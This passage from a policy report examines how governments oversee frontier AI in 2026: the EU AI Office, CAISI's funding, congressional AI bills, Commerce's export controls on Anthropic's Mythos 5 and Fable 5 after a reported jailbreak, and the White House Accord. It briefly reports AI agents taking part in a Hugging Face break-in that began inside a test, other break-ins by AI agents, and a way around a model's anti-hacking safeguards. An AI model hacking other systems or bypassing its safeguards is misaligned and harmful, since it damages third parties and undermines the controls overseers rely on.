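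The strongest powers require either cooperation from others or a willingness to enter a dispute. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, but it needs national authorities for any use of physical force, such as forcing entry to a building. The Act also lets the Commission decide whether to intervene after a serious incident involving a general-purpose model. By December 2026 the office had held its new powers for only four months. Big enforcement cases in Europe usually take years, so it is too early to conclude that the office can't use these powers.

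Meta may be an early test of the EU AI Office's capacity. By 2026, 24 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta had refused. The AI Act still applies to Meta, so the office will have to work out whether it complies some other way, which takes more staff time than checking a company against a code it has accepted.

### Pay and departures

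AI companies can easily outbid governments for the people who do this work. Gardhouse and colleagues compared yearly base pay for senior technical jobs, converted to US dollars:

| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some above $724,000 |

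The lowest company figure is more than twice the highest AI Office figure. Base pay also leaves out company shares, which can be worth a lot. The company figures come from self-reported salaries on websites, so they are less reliable than the official scales.

The AI Office's pay is mostly a problem for hiring engineers. It pays lawyers and policy staff on the same scale as engineers, which is better than the $49,000 to $74,000 UK AISI offers for policy jobs and close to its $58,000 to $101,000 for legal jobs. An employer with these pay scales will tend to have enough staff to write to companies but too few who can tell whether the answers make sense.

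In the United States, the main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, although special hiring authorities allow more for some jobs. That limit is above anything in UK AISI's range and slightly below the bottom of METR's, so it doesn't explain why CAISI is so much smaller than UK AISI. However, American AI companies probably pay more at home than in Europe, which would make CAISI's recruiting harder. CAISI's budget explains more of the difference in size. At METR's rates, $10 million would cover base pay for 29 to 50 people, with nothing left for computers, offices or pensions.

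Pay is only part of why people take these jobs. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, became CAISI's head of AI safety, and METR hires people who could earn more at a company. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July 2026 that the government should recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty". An engineer may accept a lower salary more readily for two years than for a whole career. But such a job still has to offer something besides pay, such as influence or the chance to publish, and CAISI had less of both in 2026.

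Scott Kupor, the federal government's personnel director, said in November 2025 that about 317,000 employees had left that year and that the government had hired 68,000. These figures cover every kind of job, so they don't show how many technologists left. In March 2025, the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team of about 90 technologists who built digital services for other agencies. Few of them could have tested a frontier model, but they could have helped agencies buy and use AI sensibly, which a government also needs.

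CAISI has lost staff too, according to Associated Press, and an organisation that small has few people who can take over a departing colleague's work. In the American city trials, adoption was 33% when the person who had worked on the trial was still there and 19% when they had left. Other differences between the cities may explain part of that gap, but a result is plausibly easier to forget once the people who produced it have gone.

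### Expertise, money and authority

When people say that a government lacks the capacity to deal with AI, they may mean that it lacks staff who understand the technology, money to hire enough of them, or authority to make others act on what those staff say. These shortages need different remedies, and an agency can have one without the others.

People who agree on little else praise CAISI's expertise. Transformer, funded mainly by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, argues that CAISI has the right focus but needs more capacity. Kratsios and OpenAI have supported giving it more resources. This is good evidence that CAISI has a strong reputation, but weaker evidence about its work,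 which outsiders have not been able to read since June. Staff departures could also reduce its expertise well before its reputation suffers.

More money would let CAISI test more models and test them more thoroughly, but it wouldn't give anybody a reason to act on the results. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, expects that with $20 million a year CAISI would do roughly what it does now, but a little better. A law defining CAISI's duties would make the agency harder for an administration to push aside, but could still leave companies free to ignore the agency's findings.

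The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has the staff, money and authority to crash-test cars, publish the results and set national standards based on them. A manufacturer that dislikes its results can't choose another tester. AI companies can do something similar, because they decide which independent evaluators to invite, how much access to give them and whether to keep working with them.

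The comparison with cars is slightly unfair, because everyone agrees on what a crash test should measure. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. An agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester who checks only the booking will miss. A regulator that made safety tests compulsory now might lock in bad ones. This is a fair argument for building expertise before authority, provided that the expertise does grow.

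An agency can have influence without legal authority. UK AISI has no legal authority, but its staff advise the prime minister and work with agencies that can act on its findings, while still publishing their work. CAISI's informal line to the White House could in principle give it similar influence. But if CAISI's staff only take instructions from the White House, the arrangement will make CAISI easier to control without making it more influential.

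Giving an agency authority without enough staff is also risky, as OIRA's record suggests. If Congress required CAISI to approve every frontier model before release but left its budget at $10 million, CAISI would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined. Developers would complain about the delays, with some justification, and Congress might respond by abolishing the requirement even though the problem was a lack of staff.

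## How legislatures handle AI, and how long laws take

Only Congress can give CAISI permanent duties, a larger regular budget or power over companies. To pass such a law, a legislature needs staff who understand the technology, committee time, someone responsible for moving the bill forward, and enough votes.

Most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a president's veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. From January 2027 the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks 60 votes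 are probably attainable for an AI bill but that an override would be hard unless the bill were weakened a lot.

Supporters can get around some of this by attaching their proposals to a bill that has to pass, such as the yearly defence bill. In November 2026 members of both parties were trying to add chip export limits to that bill. A president can still veto the combined bill, but that means rejecting the rest of it too.

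Even a popular bill needs time on the House floor, which the Speaker controls. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

### Staff and technical advice

Committee staff do most of the detailed work on a bill. House committees employed about 2,000 people in the 1980s. A new Republican majority cut committee staff by about a third in 1995, and by 2015 House committees employed about 1,200. Committee staff cover everything from farm subsidies to space, so few of them can work on AI full-time.

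The majority party also gets about two-thirds of the staff on most House committees. When the Democrats take over in January 2027, many experienced Republican aides will lose their jobs, and the Democrats will be hiring replacements just as they start writing their AI bills.

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on technology, after voting with little independent technical advice on projects such as a supersonic airliner. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw its work. OTA published about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence, and by the time it closed it cost about $22 million a year.

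Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. Republicans had won both houses promising a smaller government and wanted to start with Congress's own spending. Critics complained that OTA's reports often took more than a year and overlapped with work done elsewhere. Some conservatives also thought it was biased, partly because it had doubted President Reagan's missile defence programme. Closing it saved little, since OTA cost about 1% of what Congress spent on itself and its support agencies. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it.

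The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does some of OTA's work. It began assessing technologies in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019, which soon grew to more than 100 people. The team writes long assessments as well as two-page summaries, which suit busy legislators better. But GAO is mainly an auditor and, unlike OTA, it has no board of legislators overseeing its technology studies.

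Reviving OTA in its old form would not solve the problem of speed. At the four-month doubling rate, AI capabilities would grow about 23-fold during an 18-month study. But OTA's staff also advised committees informally during their studies, and such advice goes out of date less easily.

### The attempt to fund CAISI

Congress's attempt to establish CAISI in law began with broad agreement. A bipartisan House task force had recommended it in the previous Congress. In January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte argued that it was unhealthy for every new administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Kratsios agreed on behalf of the White House that Congress should write CAISI into law.

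Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, reached the House Science Committee on 25 June. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what CAISI was getting. Obernolte himself called this "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed raising the amount to $100 million a year in the *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). He also proposed deleting a sentence that limited CAISI to 15 specially appointed technical experts.

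He withdrew both amendments, saying nobody yet knew the right amount of money or number of experts. The committee then approved the bill unanimously, with the $20 million and the limit of 15 still in it.

Nobody on the committee seems to have defended the lower figure. Its Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported raising it, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million. But Babin said he worried that a larger figure might "undermine future progress on the bill". This suggests the obstacle was outside the committee, probably in what House leaders were willing to bring to the floor.

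Even the $20 million must still be appropriated before CAISI can spend it. Committees like Science can recommend a budget, but separate appropriations committees decide the binding amount, according to AIP, a federation of physics societies. If the bill became law, appropriators could still give CAISI $10 million. If they provided the full $20 million every year, the six-year total would be $120 million, little more than Obernolte thought CAISI needed for one year.

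If the bill hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Starting over may not be entirely bad for CAISI, because Lofgren is likely to chair the committee in the next Congress. She names AI as one of her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, though she expects politics to make it trickier than quantum computing or fusion.

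### The FRONTIER Act and state laws

H.R. 9363 was the easy bill because it imposed no duties on the companies. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would impose duties on them, and debate over it has mostly been about what happens to state laws, which Congress can override through preemption.

The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, but could still regulate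 how people use them. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards.

The later, more specific bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would keep generally applicable laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own purchases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

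Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, argued for a national standard at a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said that some state laws require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal data a website could use to do so. States might also define AI products differently. Large companies can afford lawyers to sort this out, but a small one may leave the state.

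Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In three years, capabilities would grow by a factor of 512 at the four-month doubling rate, and by a factor of 35 even at the older seven-month rate. His argument is strong if Congress stays as slow as it has been, because the federal rules would go unfixed while states were barred from adding their own. It would be weaker if the federal law included a quick way to update its requirements.

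A compromise is to make the federal rules a minimum, or "floor", so that states can go further. Suppose federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them three. A floor would let the state keep its three-day deadline, whereas a federal ceiling would give companies everywhere 15 days. But if the state's law also covered fewer kinds of incident than the federal law, someone would have to decide whether it was more protective overall, and companies would presumably sue over the decision.

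After the election, Trahan moved towards a federal floor, and on 19 November she published a summary of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan had not released the bill's text by 26 November, and Representative Ted Lieu was drafting a rival bill that would also set a floor.

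At the start of December 2026, the FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House, and its two main sponsors disagreed about what it should contain. None of the three panellists Keith quotes predicted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year.

### Who owns AI in Congress

Congress refers each bill to the committees responsible for its subject, and AI falls under many of them. Four bills from 2026, two of which MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes, went to five different House committees:

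| Bill | What it would do | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Put CAISI into law | Science, Space and Technology |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a frontier system slowed or shut down | Homeland Security |
| American AI Security Act | Have the National Security Agency review models before release | Energy and Commerce; Intelligence |
| China FIREWALL Act | Keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices | Oversight and Government Reform |

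These bills would also give AI oversight to different agencies, and no single committee has to consider whether the bills work together or whether each agency has enough staff. Under the American AI Security Act, for instance, the government would normally have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more. If it missed that deadline, perhaps for lack of staff, the developer could release the model anyway.

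Some Democrats want to bring Congress's work on AI together in one committee. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee, which is set up for a single subject, to "consolidate the conversation", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both houses, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hadn't taken a position. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee.

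Incoming committee chairs then lobbied against the idea because they wanted to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. A chair's power comes largely from deciding which bills in an area get hearings and votes, so losing AI would mean losing control over one of the busiest subjects in Congress. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, also said taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense".

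The chairs' motives for opposing a single AI committee are partly selfish, but their case is reasonable. Their committees already have staff and draft bills, while a new committee would need months to hire staff. A committee with sole jurisdiction can also become too friendly with the industry it oversees, as the joint committee that oversaw nuclear power in the 1950s did.

A compromise might satisfy committee chairs without speeding up legislation. When Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming in 2007, she overcame opposition from established chairs partly by giving it no power to write bills. The committee held dozens of hearings, but the House's main climate bill in 2009 still went through the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Senate never passed it. House Democrats made a similar accommodation when they formed an AI commission in December 2025, naming the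 party's senior members on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee as additional co-chairs (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025).

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus was a smaller step. It started on 19 November 2026 with 29 members, eight of them Republicans. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides says in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) that after a serious AI incident, the caucus will quickly bring in developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and staff, and will then identify possible policy responses. The caucus could save legislators time, and it gives members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute. But it is an informal group that can't compel testimony or send a bill to the floor, so it would depend on the company involved being willing to explain an incident.

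### How long laws take

Several legislatures other than Congress have passed AI laws. The table shows how long each law took, from the bill's introduction (or, for the EU, the Commission's proposal) to the date a duty first applies. It lists the parts of the EU's AI Act separately because they start to apply at different times.

| Law | Proposed | Duty starts | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
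| New York RAISE Act, registration | March 2025 | November 2026 | 20 |
| New York RAISE Act, main duties | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| EU AI Act, banned uses | April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses, original date | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses, new date | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 |

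The New York dates come from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) and, for registration, from WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

Legal duties can take effect before they can be enforced. The EU's bans applied from February 2025, but regulators could not impose fines for breaking them until that August, and the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. California's 12-month figure also somewhat understates how long the state took. SB 53 followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and counting from that bill's introduction gives about 23 months.

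Much of the time between a bill's introduction and its rules taking effect comes after legislators have voted. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after its introduction. The governor signed it in December, the state amended it the following spring, and its main duties start more than 18 months after the vote. The EU's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and its high-risk rules will now start applying 40 months after that.

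Those rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where a system's mistakes can seriously harm people. An amendment postponed their start from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules would have started. The technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, so the delay came largely from a lack of capacity to carry out the law. The amendment took only about eight months, perhaps because a postponement is much easier to agree on than a new duty.

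### Whether states can carry out their laws

American states legislate faster than the EU or Congress, but they may have fewer people to carry out their laws. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before the state published its AI plan in July 2026 and four afterwards. The researchers had not planned to study capacity, but added it to their framework because people in the first round described making decisions with whatever knowledge, staff and time they had.

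The team also read 49 AI policy documents from 19 states. In North Carolina, they found that the state was required to list and review its own AI systems, but procedures for challenging a decision influenced by AI were still advisory or unwritten. For example, the state tells its agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but the same document says it creates no enforceable right. The researchers think limited capacity and divided authority help explain the gap. The state's plan does name who is responsible for each missing step and set a date for it.

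Nine members of one state's advisory council can't show how short of staff state agencies are in general, and the council doesn't carry out its own plans. But federal evidence also suggests a shortage. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that found public evidence of implementation for fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have met others without publishing the evidence.

Utah's legislators face the same problem before passing a law. Fiefia told Keith's panel that legislators were considering mandatory audits of AI companies but wanted to avoid expanding government. But if companies choose and pay their own auditors, the state still needs someone competent enough to notice a bad audit.

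### Whether slowness filters out bad laws

Some people think a slow legislature is an advantage, because a bill that has to survive years of objections is less likely to contain serious mistakes. The AI Kill Switch Act gives this view some support. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others, but the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and used an unreleased model. The bill therefore might not have applied to the incident that prompted it, and a few months in committee would give legislators time to fix that.

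The EU's slowness helped in a different way. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, because hardly anyone outside the field was using them. ChatGPT came out while the Act was still being negotiated, so legislators were able to add such rules.

Colorado is a better test because it passed a broad AI law quickly. Legislators introduced the bill in April 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it in May despite reservations. It required companies to guard against discrimination when AI influenced important decisions, such as whom to hire. The state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Then, on 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. The original had not yet taken effect, and no court had ruled on the lawsuits from the US Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

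Supporters of slow lawmaking can argue that Colorado rushed and then had to start again, and that the two-year delay spared companies a law even the governor disliked. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". On that account, the delay gave opponents time to remove the parts of the law that would have protected people.

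Colorado's original law never applied to anyone, so the case can't settle which side is right. Nobody found out what compliance would have cost or how much discrimination the law would have prevented. The case does show that legislators can remove requirements during a delay, before there is any evidence about whether those requirements work. A law's being weakened or abandoned is therefore poor evidence that it was bad. If part of the law had taken effect on time, perhaps for the largest companies first, Colorado's legislators would have had some evidence to draw on before they rewrote it.

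## Decisions by presidents, prime ministers and their offices

While Congress debated how much power to give the government over frontier models, the White House used an existing legal power. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, one day after a warning about their safeguards. By comparison, California's SB 53, the quickest of the recent AI laws, took a year to go from a bill to a legal duty.

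### Why new problems rise to the centre

Most problems are the responsibility of an agency. If an airliner has a dangerous fault, the FAA deals with it, and the president may never hear of it. No single agency is responsible for a new problem, so several departments each handle part of it. When they disagree, none of them can overrule the others, so the dispute goes up to someone who can.

The political scientist Andrew Rudalevige studied when presidents have White House staff make a policy instead of getting it from a department. For *Managing the President's Program* (2002), he used archives to trace who had written several hundred of the proposals that presidents from Truman to Clinton sent to Congress. He treats the choice much as an economist treats a firm's choice between making a part and buying it. In his account, presidents tend to choose whichever source provides reliable information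 more easily.

Presidents relied more on their own staff when an issue was new, cut across several departments or needed a quick answer, and more on departments when it was technically complicated. Proposals written in the White House did worse in Congress. This may be partly because presidents had their own staff write the most contentious proposals, but departments also know the committees and interest groups that a bill has to satisfy.

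Frontier AI is new, moves quickly and concerns many departments, which favours handling it in the White House, but it is also technically complicated, which favours an expert agency. A president who doesn't trust any agency to explain the technology will rely on aides, and then has less reason to build an agency up. CAISI was in roughly this position in 2026.

### What the centre runs short of

Suppose a president has 30 hours a week for decisions after travel, ceremonies and foreign visitors. If 40 issues need a decision that week, each gets an average of 45 minutes. A war can easily take half of those hours, and a government can't make up the lost time by adding another president.

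In *The President's Agenda* (1982), Paul Light described how this shortage changes over a presidency. He interviewed more than a hundred White House aides and followed the domestic proposals of presidents from Kennedy onwards. Presidents had the most influence over Congress just after their election, when they and their staff knew least about the job, and they became more competent as that influence ran out. Congress eventually passed 72% of the proposals presidents sent in the first three months of their first year, 39% of those from the next three months, and 25% from the three after that.

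Presidents probably send their easiest and most popular proposals first, so delay may not explain the whole fall. But Light's cycle suggests that a president who waits to understand AI may no longer be able to get a law passed. President Trump's AI task force is due to report in February 2027, a month after the Democrats take over both houses of Congress.

The White House staff is also small. A few hundred people cover every subject from farming to war, so a president depends on a handful of advisers for each one. In 2026 the advisers on AI disagreed. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as working behind the scenes for some oversight. David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon worried that regulation would slow companies down and reduce competition.

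Officials did not divide into fixed camps on AI oversight. Bessent called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, but he also took part in the decision to restrict Anthropic's models, which was not a light form of oversight.

### The controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering the administration's request for feedback, according to Cai and Haslett's Politico report *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026).

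Bessent, Wiles, the White House cyber director Sean Cairncross and others met the next morning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had three calls with senior officials, according to *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, Hindustan Times' summary of Politico's reporting. Officials wanted him to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but he argued that they had misunderstood a narrow flaw. They reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

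Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an order the same day. Bloomberg's reporters saw the letter, and The Straits Times published their account as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no quick way to separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

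| Date in June | Step | Days since the warning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Amazon warns the White House | 0 | Unnamed sources, in several outlets |
| 12 | Officials meet and call Amodei | 1 | Unnamed sources on both sides |
| 12 | Commerce imposes the controls | 1 | Letter seen by reporters |
| 15 | Technical staff meet at Commerce | 4 | Company spokesperson |
| 26 | Selected US organisations regain Mythos 5 | 15 | Public statement by Anthropic |
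| 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | 19 | Letter seen by reporters |

The account of the meetings comes mostly from three unnamed officials who spoke to Politico. Many later articles repeat this account, so they don't confirm it. A separate Washington Post investigation, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, also found that Amazon's warning prompted the order. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN also identified Amazon as the source.

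The Post gives a longer history, based on two unnamed White House officials. Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations that would get early access to Mythos, and officials approved it. The company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency wanted export controls, but others in the administration advised against them as too drastic.

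The 24 hours reported by Politico and the several weeks reported by the Post are compatible, since officials can consider a measure for weeks and then decide in a day. But Anthropic and the administration dispute other details. A person close to Anthropic told the Post that the company had not withheld the name of a partner with Mythos access, and that the administration first threatened export controls on 12 June. Officials told Politico that Amodei was at first unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false". Only the Post reports that officials asked Trump to authorise the controls.

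### How much the technical advice counted

CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, and its head, Chris Fall, had reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer, drawing on Politico, lists seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded, none of them from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the models had been offline for a weekend.

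The most important technical finding came from Amazon, and experts disagreed about it. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to reverse the order (Stan 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). At least one researcher who had seen the underlying work described it as defensive research rather than a jailbreak (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Anthropic said other public models would do the same things.

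Officials had a reasonable argument for acting before they settled this. If a model available to hundreds of millions of people can write working attack software, waiting three days for tests could allow serious harm, whereas the government can easily undo a temporary halt. The argument would have been stronger if the letter had set a date for reviewing the evidence. But the controls applied "until further notice", and Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

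### The legal power

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

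To apply these rules to a chatbot, Commerce had to interpret them in two new ways. It treated the model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, which it had never done before. It also treated letting somebody use a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill to give Commerce power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

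Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Hoefer worries that repeated orders of this kind would come to work like a rule that no one had drafted or asked the public to comment on.

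### How the controls ended

Some of the people who had confronted Anthropic then helped it. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with the company on reopening access, according to Transformer, while Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for demands closer to what Sacks wanted. An official told the Post that Lutnick, who had played only a minor part in the Mythos debate until his department's powers were needed, was now presenting himself as Anthropic's friend.

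On 26 June Lutnick exempted a set of trusted organisations from the Mythos 5 restrictions, and four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. According to his letter, which Reuters saw and described in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for future models. The government got this commitment on future models without a law requiring it.

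OpenAI got no such letter but still limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the government asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI probably took the request seriously because it had seen its competitor Anthropic lose its main product overnight, so the controls may have had more effect on OpenAI than on Anthropic.

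### The White House Accord

After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the White House turned to a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four things:

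- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator to check them independently
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It says that turning the steps into law over time may make sense. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that some companies were already taking some of these measures. It also quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, who thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

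According to Curi, officials believe that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law. This is a better argument for the Accord than moral obligation. A board that hid an auditor's warning from investors could face lawsuits, so the Accord might create enforceable duties even though it is itself unenforceable. But securities law protects investors, so it usually would not help a hospital whose computers an AI agent had damaged.

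On 3 December the administration met the companies to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies were to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for their controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum internal standards, and would "aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance. If they meet these dates, the first auditors will start about three months after the signing, which is quick compared with most laws. The White House statement doesn't include a penalty for missing a date.

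### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, also lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles as members, with Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. The Force reports to Trump and to Wiles, so Wiles is both a member and a recipient of its report.

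The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting, and has 120 days to report, until 12 February 2027. At that meeting it commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The council will be the Force's main source of technical advice, and one of its co-chairs, Sacks, is a participant in the dispute the Force has to settle.

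According to the *Journal*, the charter treats industry as the main manager of risk and asks for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it also proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to report break-ins and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a requirement would address the delays of 2026, when governments learned of some incidents months late, but it would probably require an act of Congress.

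The Force cannot make rules or fine anyone, and the administration has announced no budget for it. Its members run departments that have money and legal powers, which are more useful than a separate budget as long as the members agree. If they disagree, the Force can do little. Representative Lori Trahan objected that it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and a later president could abolish it without anyone's approval.

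Kupor told Curi that fixed legislation risked going out of date immediately, and that the Force did not intend to write a "Ph.D. dissertation". Even 120 days is a long time given that risk, because at the four-month doubling rate, AI capabilities would double once while the Force was writing. He also told CNBC that the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk. CAISI's engineers could check some of that work, but none of the Force's leaders comes from CAISI.

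### London, Brussels and Beijing

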